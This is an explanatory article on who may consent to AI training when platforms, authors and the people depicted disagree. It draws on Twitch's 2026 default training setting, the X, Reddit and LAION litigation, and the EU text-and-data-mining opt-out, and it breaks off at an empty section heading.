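# Who can consent to AI training when hosts, authors and the people depicted differ

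## Three parties to one piece of data, and what consent does

Consent to AI training is permission to use a piece of data, such as a text, photograph, recording or computer program, to build an AI model. Developers train generative models, which produce text, images, sound or video, on enormous collections of material that people mostly made for other purposes. Much of it comes from websites and apps. A single item can involve the company that hosts it, the person who made it and the people it shows or describes, and they may disagree about whether it should be used for training. Neither law nor ethics has a settled rule about which of them decides.

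The livestreaming site Twitch, which Amazon owns, ran into this problem in August 2026. Streamers on Twitch broadcast themselves playing games, talking or making things on their own channels, while viewers type messages in a chat window. On 12 August the company announced a setting called "Training for Generative AI", which it had turned on for everyone. 404 Media's *Twitch is Mining Peoples' Streams to Train Amazon's AI* quotes the text beside the switch as "Allow your channel content to train generative AI content models at Amazon". Rijo's *Twitch and Amazon sued over 2 years of undisclosed AI training* (2026) reports that the setting applies to a channel's live streams, saved videos, clips and chat, and to the pictures and text on the channel's page.

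eWeek's *Twitch AI Training Is On by Default* (2026) points out that turning the switch off stops future training of Amazon's generative models but doesn't affect content Amazon has already used. Twitch's recommendation and moderation systems also keep processing the same content. Within hours, nearly 14,000 people had upvoted a demand that Twitch ask first, according to Engadget's *How to stop Twitch from training AI on your streams*. Mike Minton, Twitch's chief product officer, explained on a livestream why Twitch had not asked: "If it was opt in, nobody would opt in." He added that almost every service has such settings on by default, and that Twitch was unusual in letting users opt out at all.

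Twitch's AI training setting applies to a channel rather than a person. According to Twitch's help pages, when users chat on someone else's stream, that streamer's preference determines whether Amazon may train on the chat. A viewer who switches off training on her own channel therefore doesn't protect what she types elsewhere on the site.

### The contract and the lawsuit

Twitch also changed its contract with users on 12 August. The old terms let it use their content "in connection with monetizing the Twitch Services". The new terms allow use "in connection with Twitch and/or its affiliates' business", and Amazon is the affiliate. These quotations come from a complaint that Warren Pandiscia, a Connecticut streamer, filed against both companies in a federal court in San Francisco on 20 August. The Next Web's *Twitch and Amazon face a class action over livestream AI training* (2026) describes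 the complaint in detail. Pandiscia alleges that Twitch also revised its privacy notice on 12 August, adding that it uses information to develop generative AI. The January version had listed no such use.

Pandiscia has streamed for about ten years, mostly LEGO building and video games, on a channel with some 900 followers. He wants to represent every creator whose Twitch content Amazon trained on without consent, a group his lawyers put in the millions. He makes four claims. Two are for breach of contract, one express and one implied. He argues that creators let Twitch use their work to earn money from Twitch, and that building Amazon's models is a separate business. The third claim is unjust enrichment, meaning that the companies kept a benefit they should in fairness pay for. The fourth is under California's unfair competition law. Besides money, he wants the court to order the companies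 to delete the data and to stop using models to the extent that they derive from it.

These are all allegations. Neither company had filed a response by 24 August, and the court had not yet assigned a judge. Finet, in *Twitch Streamers Sue Over Alleged Use of Their Content*, expects the companies to argue that creators had already consented by accepting the general terms, even though those terms did not mention AI.

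The evidence on what Amazon did before August is thin. In 2024 an interviewer asked Minton whether Amazon used Twitch to train AI models, and he replied "Yeah, for sure", though he described prototypes, not anything at production scale. In August 2026 he said he did not know what Amazon had used. Pandiscia does not allege that any particular stream went into Nova Reel, the one Amazon model he names. He pleads only that he believes Twitch content is somewhere in Amazon's proprietary data. His lawyers treat the new contract wording as proof that the old wording did not allow training. That inference is reasonable but could be wrong, since companies also redraft clauses to spell out what they think the clauses already permitted.

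### Host, author and subject

Twitch is the *host* here, the company that runs the service where the data is stored. Amazon is the *developer*, the organisation that gathers data and trains a model on it. An *author* is whoever made the item, and a *subject* is anyone whom the item shows, quotes, describes or identifies. The *rightholder* is the person or company that owns the copyright at a given time. This may not be the author, because authors often sell their copyright or make their work for an employer who owns it from the start.

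These are roles, and one person can fill several. A minute of an ordinary gaming stream might break down like this:

| Part of the broadcast | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| The streamer talking to the camera | The streamer | The streamer |
| A viewer's chat message about the game | The viewer | The viewer, if the message or username identifies them |
| A viewer's chat message about a friend's illness | The viewer | The friend, and perhaps the viewer |
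| The game on the screen | The people who made the game | Usually nobody |

With Twitch's setting, the channel owner makes one choice for the entire minute. That seems natural for the first row, because the channel owner made the material and appears in it. In the third row, the channel owner is neither the author nor the subject of the message, and the friend it describes may not know it exists. A *third-party subject* is someone, like this friend, about whom another person supplies information.

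Voices raise the same difficulty. PC Gamer's *Twitch hit with class-action lawsuit over Amazon AI training* interprets the chat rule as covering a guest's voice. Twitch's published rule mentions only chat, but the setting applies to whole streams. The channel owner's choice would therefore presumably also cover the speech of a guest, or of a stranger who walks past the streamer's camera in the street.

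### How data reaches a model

During training, a developer's software runs through the collected examples many times, adjusting the numbers inside the model so that its outputs fit the examples better. This requires a copy of the material, which developers commonly get in one of three ways.

The first is crawling. A crawler is a program that requests web pages, saves them and follows their links to other pages. Site operators can post instructions to crawlers in a robots.txt file, and many also ban automated collection in their terms of use, as Twitch does, but a crawler can fetch a page whether or not anyone has agreed. Berg (2026) reported in *YouTube Creators Say Amazon Scrapes Videos To Train AI* that a group of YouTube creators accused Amazon in April 2026 of taking millions of videos this way and getting around YouTube's technical protections to do so. Pandiscia's lawyers cite a 2024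 paper in which Amazon researchers described cutting 20 million YouTube videos into roughly 800 million clips. Minton thinks it reasonable to assume that other companies train on almost anything public, including Twitch, "whether permitted or not".

A developer can also get data through a licensed feed, which the host, a publisher or an image agency delivers under contract, usually for money. Google agreed to pay $60 million a year to train on posts from the discussion site Reddit, according to Pandiscia's complaint, which uses the deal as a measure of what such content is worth. The people who wrote the posts did not negotiate the price. YouTube does give creators a choice. According to its help page *Your content & third-party training*, they may let outside AI companies train on their videos and may choose which companies, and the setting is off until they turn it on.

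Finally, a company may train on what its own users have uploaded. Amazon's use of Twitch is one example. Meta trains on Facebook and Instagram posts, and Google trains on part of YouTube's catalogue without letting channel owners opt out, as Engadget notes. YouTube creators can therefore choose whether other developers train on their videos, but not whether Google does.

The route by which a developer gets data largely determines whom it must deal with. A crawler's operator need not contact anyone. The buyer of a feed negotiates with the host, and a company using its own platform's data negotiates with no one, unless the terms its users clicked through count as negotiation. The developer ordinarily has no contact with the person depicted in any of these cases. Refusing one route also leaves the others open. For example, a streamer who turns off Twitch's setting does not stop outside crawlers.

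### What consent changes

In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld set out a vocabulary for rights that philosophers and lawyers still use. One person has a *claim* against another when the other owes them a duty. If a streamer has a claim that Amazon not copy her video, Amazon owes her a duty not to copy it. If Amazon owes her no such duty, it is at liberty, in relation to her, to copy it. A *power* is the ability to change these relations by one's own act, as an owner does by selling a car. A person who consents exercises a power. When the streamer agrees to a use of her video, Amazon's duty to her lapses for that use, so copying the video for it no longer wrongs her.

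A duty is owed to a particular person, and one act can breach duties to several people. Take the chat message about a friend's illness, and suppose Amazon owes both the viewer who wrote it and the friend a duty not to train on it. If the viewer consents, only the duty to the viewer ends. The channel owner's consent ends neither duty, because neither was owed to the channel owner.

The channel owner would need authority from the people concerned. Such authority is common, as when people appoint agents, authors assign their copyright to publishers, or the law lets parents decide for small children. Twitch's best defence of its chat rule is probably that viewers give the owner this authority by typing in the channel, because they have accepted Twitch's terms, Twitch's help pages explain whose preference counts, and the owner already moderates the room. The argument has some force, but moderating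 a conversation is a much smaller power than licensing it to another company, and anyone who grants the larger power has to know they are doing so. Even if the argument succeeds for viewers, it doesn't cover the friend, who typed nothing and accepted no terms.

One person's permission removes only the duty owed to that person, so if anyone else who is owed a duty refuses, the copying still wrongs them. This applies only where such duties exist, and people dispute whether hosts, authors or subjects have any claim against AI training.

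### When consent is valid

A person can say yes, or appear to, without exercising the power at all. Four conditions have to hold.

The person must have *standing to consent*, which is the authority to give or refuse the permission sought. Pandiscia has that authority for his own voice and face, but not for the artwork of the games he plays.

They must also know what they are agreeing to. If Pandiscia's account is right, nobody could have met this condition before 12 August, because Twitch had not told users that their streams might train Amazon's models. Users still had incomplete information after that date. The chief product officer does not know what Amazon has used, so a streamer with 900 followers can hardly be expected to know.

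They must also be free to refuse without losing much. Twitch does fairly well by its streamers here, since the switch takes a minute to find and Minton said that using it doesn't affect how easily viewers discover a channel. Some users did report that the switch turned itself back on. Viewers are worse off, because the only way to keep a message out of training on a channel that allows it is not to send the message. The default also raises doubt about whether someone who never touched the setting decided anything. Minton's remark that nobody would opt in suggests that most did not, although people also tend to leave opt-in settings alone, so a low opt-in rate would partly reflect the many who never looked.

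The last condition is scope, meaning that the actual use must be the one the person agreed to. Pandiscia's express contract claim is essentially about scope. Letting Twitch run advertisements beside a streamer's videos is very different from letting Amazon use them for a text-to-video model that it sells to other businesses. Twitch's own example of training, in which streamers' audio improves automatic captions on Twitch and elsewhere at Amazon, falls somewhere between the two.

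Standing to consent is different from standing to sue, which is the right to bring a particular complaint before a court. Pandiscia brings no copyright claim, and his lawyers explain that Twitch streams are not registered with the US Copyright Office. American law generally requires registration before the owner of a domestic work can sue for infringement, but not before the owner can license it. He could therefore sell a developer permission to train on his own commentary, even though he could not now sue that developer for infringing his copyright in it. He is also asking to sue on behalf of millions of creators for whom he could never have consented. His lawyers argue that Twitch's systems are "incapable of obtaining" the agreement of everyone in a conversation. They rely on a California privacy statute that generally requires the consent of all participants to record a confidential conversation,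 though a public chat room may not count as confidential.

There are five serious positions on who may permit training. The first is that the host decides, because it controls the site and holds a licence from its users. The second is that authors decide, or whoever has acquired their copyright. The third is that the people depicted decide, because a person's face, voice and private facts remain theirs to control no matter who recorded them. The fourth requires agreement from all three, or from a body that represents them as a group. The fifth is that training on material anyone can already view breaches no duty to anyone, so it needs no consent.

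## The host's case: control of the site and a licence from users

A host owns or rents the computers that run its site, and it pays for the work they do to answer each crawler's requests. Bots produce about half of all web traffic, according to Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025), and publishers describe crawlers that return thousands of times a day, often disguised as people using ordinary browsers.

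In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that scrapes websites, copying their data automatically and in bulk, and sells the results. The judge, Alsup (2024), summarised X's figures in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*. According to X, scrapers accounted for only three to five percent of its traffic but 99 percent of requests in some parts of the site, because they request pages that people rarely open. X alleged that the extra servers it needed cost more than $100 million a year. If that is right, a developer should have to ask before sending in its crawlers, because they use servers that the host pays for.

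The host is also the only party a developer can realistically bargain with. X's users write about 500 million posts a day, many of them under pseudonyms, and no developer could negotiate with each author. A host has lawyers, can set a price and holds a copy of every post. It can also insist on conditions that no individual user could enforce. Shopifreaks' *Reddit's DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026) reports that Reddit's licence to Google names specific prohibited uses. Reddit also requires its partners to delete posts that users have removed.

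These arguments support different kinds of authority. A host that owns servers may turn visitors away, whoever wrote the pages. But to sell permission to copy what users wrote, the host needs rights from those users. It usually gets them through a licence that users grant when they accept the terms of service.

### What users grant

X's terms of September 2023 are fairly typical. Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California went through them in detail in his May 2024 order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*. Users keep the copyright in their posts and give X a "worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free license (with the right to sublicense)". X may use, copy, process, adapt and distribute the posts in any medium, including media not yet invented.

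A *non-exclusive* licence leaves the user free to give the same permission to anyone else. An American appeals court has described the holder of such a licence as having "no more than a privilege that protects him from a claim of infringement". In Hohfeld's terms, users have released X from its duty not to copy their posts. Strangers still owe users that duty, but X has no claim of its own against strangers who copy the posts.

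Data deals depend on the right to *sublicense*, which lets X pass its permission on to a developer. The developer gets only the permission X had. If a user posts a photographer's picture without asking, X has no permission to copy it and so has none to pass on. Terms of service usually make users promise that they hold the necessary rights. That promise lets the host hold users responsible, but it doesn't bind the photographer. Reddit's user agreement extends the licence to any name, voice or likeness that comes with a post, but a user can agree to that only for herself, not for a sister who appears in her photo.

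Some licences also have a *purpose clause*, such as Twitch's old limit to monetising its own services, and a host can't sublicense content for a purpose its own licence doesn't cover. X's 2023 licence had no obvious limit of this kind. Read literally, its words "use" and "process" are broad enough to cover training, although many users accepted them long before training chatbots on tweets was widely known. In November 2024, X added a sentence that expressly covers training its AI models, which removed the doubt for newer posts. The doubt remains for older posts unless the new terms also apply to them.

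### What Reddit and Stack Overflow sold

When Reddit filed for its stock market listing in February 2024, it told investors that it had signed data licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. Google's contract, at $60 million a year, presumably makes up most of that. OpenAI signed its own agreement with Reddit in May. Both companies get Reddit's posts through a programming interface, so they don't need to crawl the site.

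Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, made agreements with Google and OpenAI in the same months. Unlike Reddit's users, Stack Overflow's publish under a Creative Commons licence, a standard public licence that lets anyone copy and adapt their answers, even commercially, if they credit the author and share any adaptation on the same terms. OpenAI could therefore have copied the answers under those conditions without paying Stack Overflow. Much of what it bought was convenient access, which Stack Overflow could sell without asking anyone.

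Many contributors were still angry. Ars Technica reported in May 2024 that some had deleted their answers or replaced them with protest messages. One man overwrote his most popular answers because he couldn't delete them. Within an hour, moderators had restored the text and suspended his account for a week. Stack Overflow had a decent reason for this that was unrelated to OpenAI. Other programmers rely on the answers, and contributors had agreed to a permanent licence. But a contributor who was happy for programmers to use an answer, but not for OpenAI to train on it, had no way to say so on the site and could only try to remove the answer for everyone.

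### X Corp. v. Bright Data

X's terms forbid scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without its written consent, and X sells access to the same posts by subscription. X relied on the scraping ban when it sued Bright Data, but Judge Alsup dismissed the whole complaint in May 2024. He separated the allegation that Bright Data had improperly used X's computers from the allegation that it had copied and sold users' posts.

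Alsup held that federal copyright law displaced X's claims about copying. He relied on *conflict preemption*, under which state law, including contract law, gives way when enforcing it would obstruct the purposes of a federal statute. He gave three reasons. Allowing the claims would let X decide who else may copy its users' posts, a choice that copyright law leaves to the users. It would eliminate fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, because anyone who wanted to rely on it would have to pay X first. And it would give X control over material that copyright leaves free for everyone, such as usernames, likes and very short comments.

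X could in principle ask its users for exclusive rights. But American law protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post, largely because someone else supplied it, and Alsup thought X didn't ask because owning the posts would put that protection at risk. In his view, X wanted an owner's power to exclude others without an owner's responsibilities. He added that a platform suing to protect its users' privacy might fare better, since privacy falls outside copyright law. But X was willing to let others copy the posts if they paid.

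The usual reply is that copyright binds everyone, whereas a contract binds only those who agree to it. For example, an archive that doesn't own the copyright in a box of letters may still admit readers on condition that they don't photograph them, and a reader who signs the form and then does so has breached the agreement. The law firm Skadden (2024) pointed out that courts had long asked whether a contract claim contained some "extra element" beyond copyright, and that Alsup's ruling arguably departed from this approach. It also suggested that he might have decided differently if X had held an exclusive licence.

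The archive analogy works for a reader who signs a form, but X's terms purport to bind anyone who looks at the site, and a contract with the entire public is hard to tell apart from a property right. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, defends Alsup's decision on roughly this ground, arguing that private terms shouldn't be able to undo a balance Congress struck. A more basic limit is that a host's terms might not cover the scraping at all. In January 2024 another San Francisco judge ruled that Bright Data had not broken Meta's terms by scraping Facebook and Instagram, as NDTV's *Elon Musk's X Corp Loses Lawsuit Against Israeli Data-Scraping Company* recounts. The terms governed people using their accounts, and Bright Data had collected public pages without logging in.

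X's claims about access to its servers did better. In California, someone who interferes with another's equipment without taking it away is liable only if the interference does real harm, and in May 2024 X had alleged hardly any. X then added the figures about traffic and costs, and alleged that Bright Data got around X's limits by using fake accounts and rotating through millions of internet addresses. In November Alsup let the claims about access go ahead but still refused the ones about copying. He compared X to a historian whose book contains other people's quotations and plain facts. The historian might sue a rival who got hold of the manuscript unlawfully, but couldn't sue merely because the rival copied the quotations and facts.

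A host has an interest in its machines and another in its contracts, but neither makes it the owner of the posts. Its interest in the machines is solid but limited. A crawler that copies a small forum slowly, at night, may do no measurable harm, and then the forum's owner can block it but probably can't sue for trespass. The law on the contract interest is still unsettled. MLex's *X Corp. nears settlement with Bright Data in US case over data-scraping* (2025) reports that X and Bright Data told the court in June 2025 that they had agreed in principle to settle, so an appeals court is unlikely to review Alsup's reasoning in this case.

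### Reddit's lawsuits

Reddit sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, in a California state court in June 2025. It alleged that Anthropic's bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times and copied posts to train Claude. Its five claims were breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to its servers, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition. Reddit made no copyright claim, but Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court.

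Thompson reasoned that each of Reddit's claims would require proof of more than copying, such as proof that Anthropic had broken rules about access or got around measures that protect users' privacy. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) goes through this reasoning claim by claim. In its unfair competition claim, Reddit alleges, among other things, that Anthropic told the public it obeyed robots.txt files while it ignored Reddit's. Crowell & Moring (2026), another law firm, takes the ruling as a sign that a platform's user agreement can support liability by itself.

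That may prove too optimistic for hosts. Rijo (2026) stresses in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that the ruling settles only which court hears the case. Thompson wrote that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, but she was relying on Reddit's allegations. Anthropic's lawyer accepted at the hearing that the agreement allows bots onto the site but prohibits scraping. He also called Reddit's contract theory "an allegation of a bargain". By late September 2026 the case was back in San Francisco Superior Court, and Anthropic had not yet had to answer the allegations on their merits.

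Alsup and Thompson, who sit in the same federal district, reached seemingly contradictory results because they answered different questions. Thompson asked whether Reddit's claims were equivalent to copyright claims, because otherwise they didn't belong in her court. Alsup was willing to assume that X's contract rights were different from copyright, and asked whether enforcing them would undermine copyright. Anthropic can presumably still make Alsup's argument in the state court. Fair use has helped developers against authors who sued over books, but it is not a defence to contract claims. If Reddit can enforce its contract, a host could forbid training that the users who wrote the posts had no power to stop.

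Reddit has a better privacy argument than X had. It says that Anthropic's scraping interferes with Reddit's promise to protect its users' privacy. The deletion clause in Reddit's data deals lends this some support, because Reddit can't enforce that clause against a scraper. A sceptical judge may still ask how much Reddit would have objected if Anthropic had paid.

Reddit's other big lawsuit concerns copying that did not use its servers. In October 2025, in New York, it sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and three data-scraping businesses. Reddit (2025) alleged that the three had taken its users' posts from Google's search results, collecting almost three billion results pages in two weeks. Reddit can't base a claim against that copying on the cost of running its own computers. It relied mainly on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass technical measures that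 control access to copyrighted works. The measures in this case were Google's.

SerpApi, one of the scraping businesses, answered that Reddit was suing over other people's property. "But Reddit doesn't own it. The people who wrote it own it," its founder wrote in a statement carried by The Salem News. In July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act claims proceed. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reports his view that the statute protects businesses like Reddit against injuries of this sort. According to Loeb & Loeb (2026), Reddit had standing to seek an injunction partly because it had written tens of thousands of the posts and comments itself, which made it their author as well as their host. Engelmayer dismissed the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims because copyright law displaced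 them, though Thompson had not found Reddit's California versions displaced.

A host needs a technical barrier to benefit from this statute, and a notice isn't enough. In December 2025 another New York judge ruled that a crawler doesn't violate the statute by ignoring robots.txt (Sookman, 2025). The barrier in Reddit's case was Google's SearchGuard system, which is designed to keep bots out.

Hosts have also tried to refuse access that their users allow. Perplexity sells a browser assistant that, at users' request, logs into their Amazon accounts and shops for them. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that a judge sided with Amazon in March 2026, reasoning that under computer misuse law the customers' permission could not replace Amazon's. A federal appeals court ruled on the case in August, and the litigation continues in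 the lower court. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the appeals court noted that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. The dispute did not involve training, but it raises a similar question about whether a user's permission is enough without the host's. It is less clear that a customer can let others into Amazon's computers to fetch her shopping list, even though she is free to share the list itself.

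### Agreement by terms of service

Any rights a host gets from its users depend on their having accepted its terms, which hardly anyone reads. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed shoppers on the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those left too quickly to have read much of it. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Those who opened its terms of service spent an average of 51 seconds on them, though a proper reading would have taken at least 15 minutes. Of the students, 98 percent missed a clause requiring users to give up their first-born child as payment.

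Users don't read the licence they grant a host, but people don't read their insurance policies either, and courts enforce those. For much of what a host does, the unread licence is harmless. Someone who posts a joke on X wants X to show it to people, so a clause that lets X copy and display the joke only spells out what she asked for. But nothing about posting a joke suggests that a company will use it to build a language model, so permission for training has to come entirely from the written terms.

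Publicity can sometimes alert users who don't read a site's terms. When Adobe changed the terms of its design software in 2024, customers suspected that it wanted to train on their work, and the outcry forced the company to promise that it wouldn't. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a student note in the Texas Law Review, cites this as evidence of how much people dislike the practice. But Adobe's customers pay for their software, and many are professionals who watch for such changes. Members of a free discussion forum are less likely to notice when its terms change.

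In February 2024 staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to its terms. They cited the commission's old case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses. The company had applied a looser privacy policy to details it had already collected from customers under an earlier one. The warning was guidance and not a new rule, and it left companies free to make changes that they announce clearly and apply only to later posts. A month later Reddit disclosed that the commission was looking into its sale of user content for AI training.

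Even users who read the new terms can only accept them or leave, however long ago they joined. *Training AI on User-Generated Content* argues that platforms added training to their licences without giving users anything in return. American courts generally enforce such changes if the company makes them properly. Users who leave lose their contacts and audience, and their old posts may stay under the licence, since Reddit's is perpetual and irrevocable. The note proposes that states treat training on user content without specific, informed consent as a deceptive trade practice, which would in effect require companies to ask first.

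Courts' enforcement of a clause doesn't show that users consented to training in any fuller sense. A user has standing to license her own posts, so the host is relying on permission from the right person. But she probably didn't know about the clause, and she couldn't refuse it without losing her account. A clear notice and a real option to refuse without penalty would fix most of this for new posts. Reddit and X could provide both, though they would then have less to sell.

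### The host's own claims and its users' claims

A developer that buys a data feed gets fast, orderly access to the host's servers and permission to copy users' posts under one contract. The host controls the access and owns whatever it has written or built itself, so it can sell or withhold these without asking its users. The permission to copy posts comes from the users and depends on their agreement to the host's terms. It does not cover material they had no right to license, or include consent from the people they wrote about.

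A host's refusal has limits too. The host can block access to its servers, and perhaps hold visitors to its terms, but its users may still offer the same words elsewhere. X's lawyers conceded to Alsup that users remain free to sell or license their own posts to anyone, including Bright Data.

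## The author's case: copyright, reservations and licences

X conceded that users can license their own posts to anyone, so perhaps developers should ask the users for permission, not the platform. Professional authors have demanded something like this for years. More than 15,000 writers, including Margaret Atwood and Dan Brown, endorsed an open letter calling on AI companies to get authors' consent, credit them and pay them fairly. In *Consent and Compensation*, law professors Pasquale and Sun (2024) argue that training without permission erodes the control that copyright exists to give authors over their work.

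### Reward and control

One reason to ask authors for consent is that they did the work. John Locke argued in 1689 that people who mix their labour with something unowned acquire a claim to the result, and a novel owes more to its author's labour than most things people own. Pasquale and Sun add a practical argument. Search engines sent readers to an author's page, whereas a chatbot tends to supply a substitute without citing the works it most resembles. If authors can't earn a living, developers will eventually run short of new writing to train on.

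These arguments support payment better than they support a veto. If a developer owes a novelist something for her labour, paying her may settle the debt whether or not she agreed to the use. Pasquale and Sun propose a levy on AI companies, which would go to copyright owners who haven't objected or sold a licence. Owners who do object could have their works removed from a developer's databases, but only after documenting an infringement, so they wouldn't have a right to be asked first.

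Explaining why an author might refuse even good money requires an argument about control. Immanuel Kant offered one in a 1785 essay against pirate printers. He saw a book as a speech that the author makes to the public through a publisher, so an unauthorised printer makes the author speak without permission. The argument works well against a model that reproduces a writer's passages or presents imitations as hers, but less well against training itself, which uses a novel as one text among millions and does not publish it. Authors have also never controlled everything readers do with a book. A reader may use a thriller to learn how to write a rival one, even if its author would dislike that.

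Copyright gives these moral claims legal force. In EU law it includes the "exclusive right to authorise or prohibit" reproduction of a work in any form, in whole or in part. Unlike X's terms of service, it binds people who never agreed to it. A developer has to copy a work to train on it, so it needs a licence unless an exception applies. American developers rely mainly on fair use. European law has a specific exception for automated analysis, but copyright owners can opt their works out.

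### Article 4(3)

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone, including a commercial company, to copy works for *text and data mining* if they have lawful access to them. The directive defines this as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. The exception does not apply if "rightholders" have expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for material online (Article 4(3)). People usually call such a reservation an opt-out.

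Suppose an illustrator in Spain publishes drawings on her own website. Copyright gives her a claim against anyone who copies them, but the exception removes that claim against a developer who copies them for mining. If she posts a valid reservation, she gets the claim back, and the developer needs a licence from her. If she does nothing, perhaps because she has never heard of the directive, the developer may copy the drawings. It would be odd to call this consent, since she hasn't decided anything. The legislature gave the permission, which she can cancel for her own works.

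She can't reserve her rights against everyone. Article 3 contains a separate exception for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research, and she can't opt out of it.

Most of the difficulty has been over the form a reservation must take. The words "such as" suggest that machine-readable means are only an example, but Germany's version of the rule makes an online reservation effective only if it is machine-readable. Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code* reports that the Amsterdam District Court required the same in October 2024, in a dispute over a news aggregator that reused publishers' feeds. The court relied on Recital 18, part of the directive's preamble, but that recital also lists a website's terms and conditions among its examples of machine-readable means.

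### Kneschke v. LAION

In April 2023, the German stock photographer Robert Kneschke found "heaps" of his pictures in a dataset from LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, and asked LAION to remove them. LAION replied that it held only links to images, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024).

This was true of the finished dataset, which pairs 5.85 billion web addresses of images with descriptions, but LAION had downloaded the images to make it. In the second half of 2021 it took an existing American list of addresses and captions, downloaded each picture, and used software to filter out pairs that didn't match well enough. Kneschke sued over one of these downloads, a preview image on a picture agency's website that prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". These details come from the German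 Federal Court of Justice's summary, which CEPIC, the picture agencies' association, published in English as *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026).

Kneschke argued that the agency's ban was a reservation. He lost in Hamburg's regional court in September 2024 and on appeal in December 2025. The appeal court had to decide whether a photographer could rely on a ban his agency had written, and whether a ban in ordinary prose counted as a reservation.

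The Hamburg court ruled for the photographer on the agency's authority. It treated the agency's reservation as his because he had used the agency to market his pictures, according to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025). *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that it made no difference whether the agency's licence was exclusive. The agency's objection counted because the photographer, who had a copyright claim, relied on it. X, with a non-exclusive licence from its users, had no copyright claim of its own against a scraper.

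The judges did not have to consider what happens when an agency and a photographer disagree. An agency might reserve its whole catalogue so that it can sell training licences, while one of its photographers is happy for anyone to train on her work. Or a photographer might object to training when the agency has made no reservation, and she can't add one to a website she doesn't run. Bird & Bird advise both sides to settle this in their contracts, including the form of reservation the agency must use.

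Kneschke lost on the wording of the ban. According to Morgan Lewis' *AI and Copyright Judicial Landscape in Germany* (2026), a machine had to be able to interpret the text in an automated process, not just capture it. Kneschke pointed out that tools like ChatGPT can read terms of service, but the court looked at the technology of 2021, when LAION made the download. He also argued that someone could easily have programmed a suitable tool at the time, but the court rejected this because he had raised it too late. LAION's software could already match pictures with captions, but the court said this did not show that a program could evaluate "extensive terms of use" (translation from heise online's *AI Training*).

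Requiring a machine-readable form makes some sense, because nobody can read the terms of billions of pages before crawling them. But anyone at LAION who had read the agency's ban would have understood it. The court also divided the burden of proof in a way that is hard on individuals. A developer must generally show that there was no reservation, but if there is one, the rightholder must prove that machines could read it. Kneschke therefore had to prove that software could have read the reservation on somebody else's website several years earlier.

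Kneschke would have lost even if his reservation had been correctly formatted. The court held that LAION also qualified for the research exception, although commercial developers use its dataset, and he could not opt out of that exception. LAION owed him no payment, because the legislature had chosen not to require one.

### The Federal Court and the Advocate General

The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's appeal on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed the download was a reproduction, which left the question of whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one image with one caption isn't data mining, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of mining.

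Koch announced no decision date at the hearing. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), on a German news site, has since reported that the decision is due on 17 December 2026. That decision may not end the case, because the Federal Court of Justice must send unsettled questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) described the judges as poised to do so.

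In a related case before the EU court, Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, is suing Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, delivered his opinion on 3 November. He recommended leaving the questions about training unanswered, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles, according to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (CJEU, 2026). He still discussed the questions, but cautions in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that his views on such hypothetical matters are sometimes provisional.

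He accepts that rightsholders can reserve their rights through robots.txt or Google-Extended, Google's own label for refusing AI uses. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he thinks even terms of use may be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. On that view, the agency's ban, which failed for 2021, might well succeed against a download made today. The Hamburg judges also left that possibility open.

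Szpunar suggests that rightholders check whether developers respect a reservation by reading the summaries of training data that the EU's AI Act requires. But a photographer is unlikely to learn from a summary whether a developer used a particular picture. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) objects more broadly that Szpunar assumes publishers can bargain with Google, although no competition authority has found that they can. A publisher that depends on Google for its readers may have the right to refuse but not dare to use it.

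In November 2025, a Munich court held in a case against OpenAI that the mining exception covers copying to assemble training data but not the copying involved in training the model. According to the summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025), a Bavarian legal database, the court reasoned that training does more than prepare for mining. If the court is right, authors would be in a much stronger position, because a developer would need a licence to train even if nobody had reserved their rights. Szpunar takes the opposite view, and the case has gone to appeal.

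### Authors who don't own the copyright

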